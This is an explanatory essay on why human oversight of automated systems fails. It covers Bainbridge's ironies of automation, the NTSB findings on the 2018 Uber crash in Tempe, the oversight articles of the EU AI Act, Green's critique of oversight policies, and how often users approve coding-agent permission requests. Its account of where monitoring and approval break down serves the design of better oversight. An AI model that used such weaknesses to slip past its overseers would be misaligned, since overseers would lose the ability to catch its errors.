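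Making a machine more reliable can reduce accidents even if its supervisor gets worse at rescuing it. Suppose a robot tractor needs rescuing 250 times a year, and its well-practised supervisor fails in 1 per cent of rescues, which causes 2.5 accidents a year. An upgrade cuts the rescues to one a year, but the supervisor, now out of practice, fails half the time. Accidents fall to one every two years, although each rescue is 50 times as likely to fail. Assuming that she still fails only 1 per cent of the time would give a mistaken estimate of one accident a century.

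Bainbridge argues from earlier studies and industrial experience, and doesn't measure how much skill operators lose. She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training, so automation may not save on training. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, looked for the same ironies in case studies from three fields and found that they persisted despite faster and more reliable technology.

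### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The crash's lessons about supervision apply whether or not any of the software used RL. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation of the crash as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

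The vehicle's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It identified the imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, when the braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent a crash. Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, and relied on the operator to step in.

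The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash, looked up about 1 second before it, and started steering 0.02 seconds before impact. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the collision.

By most tests, this operator was well prepared. She had completed a training programme of at least three weeks, had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and had won an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Nothing blocked her view, and she could have braked without anyone's permission. What she lacked was attention, and Uber had removed several things that might have helped her keep it or made up for losing it:

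- Until autumn 2017, each vehicle carried two people. Uber moved to a single operator so that it could run more vehicles, and gave her a tablet for noting unusual events, which had been the second person's job.
- Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. The checks they did make between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 people breaking the phone policy. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's videos.
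- The car came with Volvo's own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, that braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency, the pedestrian's unsafe crossing, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. The investigators described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully when it rarely fails. One crash can't show how common this is, and watching television is more deliberate than letting one's mind wander. But the 18 earlier violations suggest that other operators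 also found the job hard to do as Uber had designed it.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including many that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and some AI in regulated products. A fertiliser app would probably not be high-risk under the Act, but the requirements are still a useful checklist for one.

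Article 13 covers the instructions a developer must supply. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, they must include the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy or put people at risk. They must also describe the oversight measures, the maintenance the system needs and any changes the developer has planned, which matters for an agent that keeps learning. If the farm adviser were high-risk, its developer would have to tell users that its advice is often wrong after heavy rain, not just that it is 80 per cent accurate overall.

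Article 14 covers the overseers. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the system must enable them to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware that people tend to rely on such systems automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
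- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

For some biometric identification systems, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use high-risk systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support.

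Articles 14 and 26 together directly address four of the five conditions. Neither explicitly requires that overseers have enough time for each decision, though "support" could include it.

The clause on automation bias is also weaker than it looks, because people who are aware of a bias may still be unable to resist it. In the experiment with the simulated drone, an indicator showed people throughout the storm that the automatic inspection had become unreliable, and most still used it. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", but doesn't specify what share of errors they should catch or how a developer should test this. A regulator could therefore ask for experiments with real overseers or accept a warning in the manual. Technical standards should make the duties clearer, but the European Commission acknowledged that the European standards bodies had missed their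 August 2025 deadline.

That delay is one reason the duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them shortly before that date. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The later date would probably apply to a sepsis adviser sold as a medical device.

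Some systems will have even longer to comply. The text of the Omnibus on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, includes a grace period for any model of system already on the market when the duties begin. The developer can keep selling new units without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Companies therefore have a reason to release systems before the deadline and then avoid significant design changes, even ones that would make oversight easier.

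The Omnibus rewrote the AI literacy duty, which already applies. Developers and users of AI systems must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of understanding.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviewed 41 such policies. Green argued that the evidence suggests people can't do the oversight required, so the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility by pointing to the person in charge. *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (Green and Kak, 2021) notes that people are now supervising algorithms that governments adopted to make up for human weaknesses, which is Bainbridge's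 objection applied to government.

The Tempe crash shows how an overseer can attract the blame, since the NTSB named the operator in its probable cause and listed Uber's decisions among the contributing factors. But the NTSB also made recommendations to Uber, Arizona and federal regulators, so an inquiry doesn't have to stop at the overseer.

People do catch some errors, as the doctors in the simulated ward did, so human oversight may still be worth having. The operator in Tempe could probably have prevented the death if she had been watching. Green's first criticism is therefore too sweeping if it means that people can never oversee algorithms. It is stronger if it means that nobody should assume they can without testing it. The doctors had to respond to each recommendation, while the operator had to notice a rare event unprompted, and designers can use this difference.

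The second criticism is harder to answer. Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight in addition to accuracy and risk management, so developers can't use an overseer as a substitute for either. But an agency could still approve a doubtful system because a caseworker has the final say, even if the caseworker accepts nearly all of its outputs.

Green's alternative is institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, but it would be slow, and a review board can approve things by habit just as a caseworker can. It also suits a government deciding on a benefits system better than a farmer choosing an app.

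### Approving what an agent does

Coding agents are language models that edit files and run commands on a user's computer. They often ask for permission first, which gives many people a new kind of oversight job. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93 per cent of these requests.

That figure alone doesn't show that people are careless, because most requests may be harmless. An approval rate, like the rate at which people follow advice, doesn't show whether people reject what they should. To find out, researchers would have to check which requests people approved, or include some harmful requests in a safe test environment.

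Many users stop reviewing each action as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent among the most experienced. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between two user messages), compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which go wrong more often.

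Most turns lasted less than a minute, which makes them easy to watch. The longest 0.1 per cent of turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, and few people will watch closely for that long. These figures come from the company that sells the agent, and both the models and people's habits have changed since.

Independent evidence is more limited and relies more on what people say they do. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99. The developers valued agents but kept control of the design and used their expertise to direct the agent's work. A beginner who can't judge the code can't do this, and asking for their permission doesn't give them the knowledge they lack.

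Permission requests are therefore a usability problem. If an agent asks 100 times a day and each answer takes ten seconds, the user spends about 17 minutes a day answering mostly unnecessary questions. She soon learns that "yes" is nearly always right. A technical command may also give her little idea of what will happen if she agrees. It would be better for the agent to state the consequence, such as "this permanently deletes 40 customer records", and to ask only when the action is hard to undo or affects other people.

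Developers can reduce the number of permission requests without removing protection by limiting what the agent can reach. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic reported that confining its agent to certain files and network connections cut permission requests by 84 per cent in internal use. These limits replace some of the user's routine decisions, but the drop in requests doesn't show whether she makes the remaining decisions better.

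### What organisations can do

Of the common measures, testing with real users before release has the best support, at least as a way to find problems. Watching nurses revealed that dark rooms were spoiling the eye photographs, and several experiments described earlier found that people's ratings of a system didn't match how well they performed with it. A test of oversight should include planted failures, some of them late in a long, uneventful session. It should record how many failures the overseer catches and how many good actions she stops. No study described here compares accident rates between organisations that test this way and those that don't.

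Training helps with skill more than with attention. Bainbridge recommended short periods of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. Operators can't rehearse unforeseen faults, so she thought training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Classroom teaching alone is a poor substitute for practice, because people forget knowledge they never use. The Tempe operator had practised on a closed course with dummy pedestrians, but this didn't help when she wasn't looking at the road.

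Limits on workload are well supported in principle, but the right limit is uncertain. Before the crash, Uber allowed up to 4.5 hours of driving without a break. Afterwards it required a break after 2 hours and capped time in the driver's seat at 4 hours a shift. Even 2 hours is four times the half-hour in Bainbridge's account, although a driver has more to look at than someone watching a quiet control panel. In offices, the limit should be on the number of cases. In comments reported by the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green said that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule. An overseer with 240 cases in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, without breaks.

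A staged release limits the damage while people learn how a system fails. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it used a one-mile loop with a maximum speed of 25 mph instead of 45. That cuts the braking distance by more than two-thirds, because it grows with the square of speed. But a small trial can miss a rare failure. If the farm adviser makes a disastrous recommendation in one of every 100 field-weeks, a trial of 100 field-weeks has a 37 per cent chance of including none. A trial of 300 reduces that to 5 per cent, if it includes the kind of weather that causes the failure.

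Incident reporting can reveal problems that tests did not cover, but only if somebody notices them and feels able to speak up. Before the crash, Uber encouraged operators to report one another, but nobody reported the operator involved. She worked alone by then, so no colleague was in the car to see her phone. Automatic records are a useful supplement if someone reads them. After the crash, Uber installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. The NTSB judged that the camera and the return of a second operator only began to address the weaknesses in oversight.

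Everyone who oversees a system needs the power to stop it and should be able to do so without fear of punishment. After the Tempe crash, Uber began to let any employee ask for testing to be suspended over a safety concern. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, organisations will have to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a serious enough risk. Stopping must also be safe. Google's cooling system could return the building to its ordinary controls, but a car on a motorway or an aircraft in flight can't simply switch off.

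A stop button does not help if the failure is over before anyone can press it. For such cases, Bainbridge advised building a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the process.
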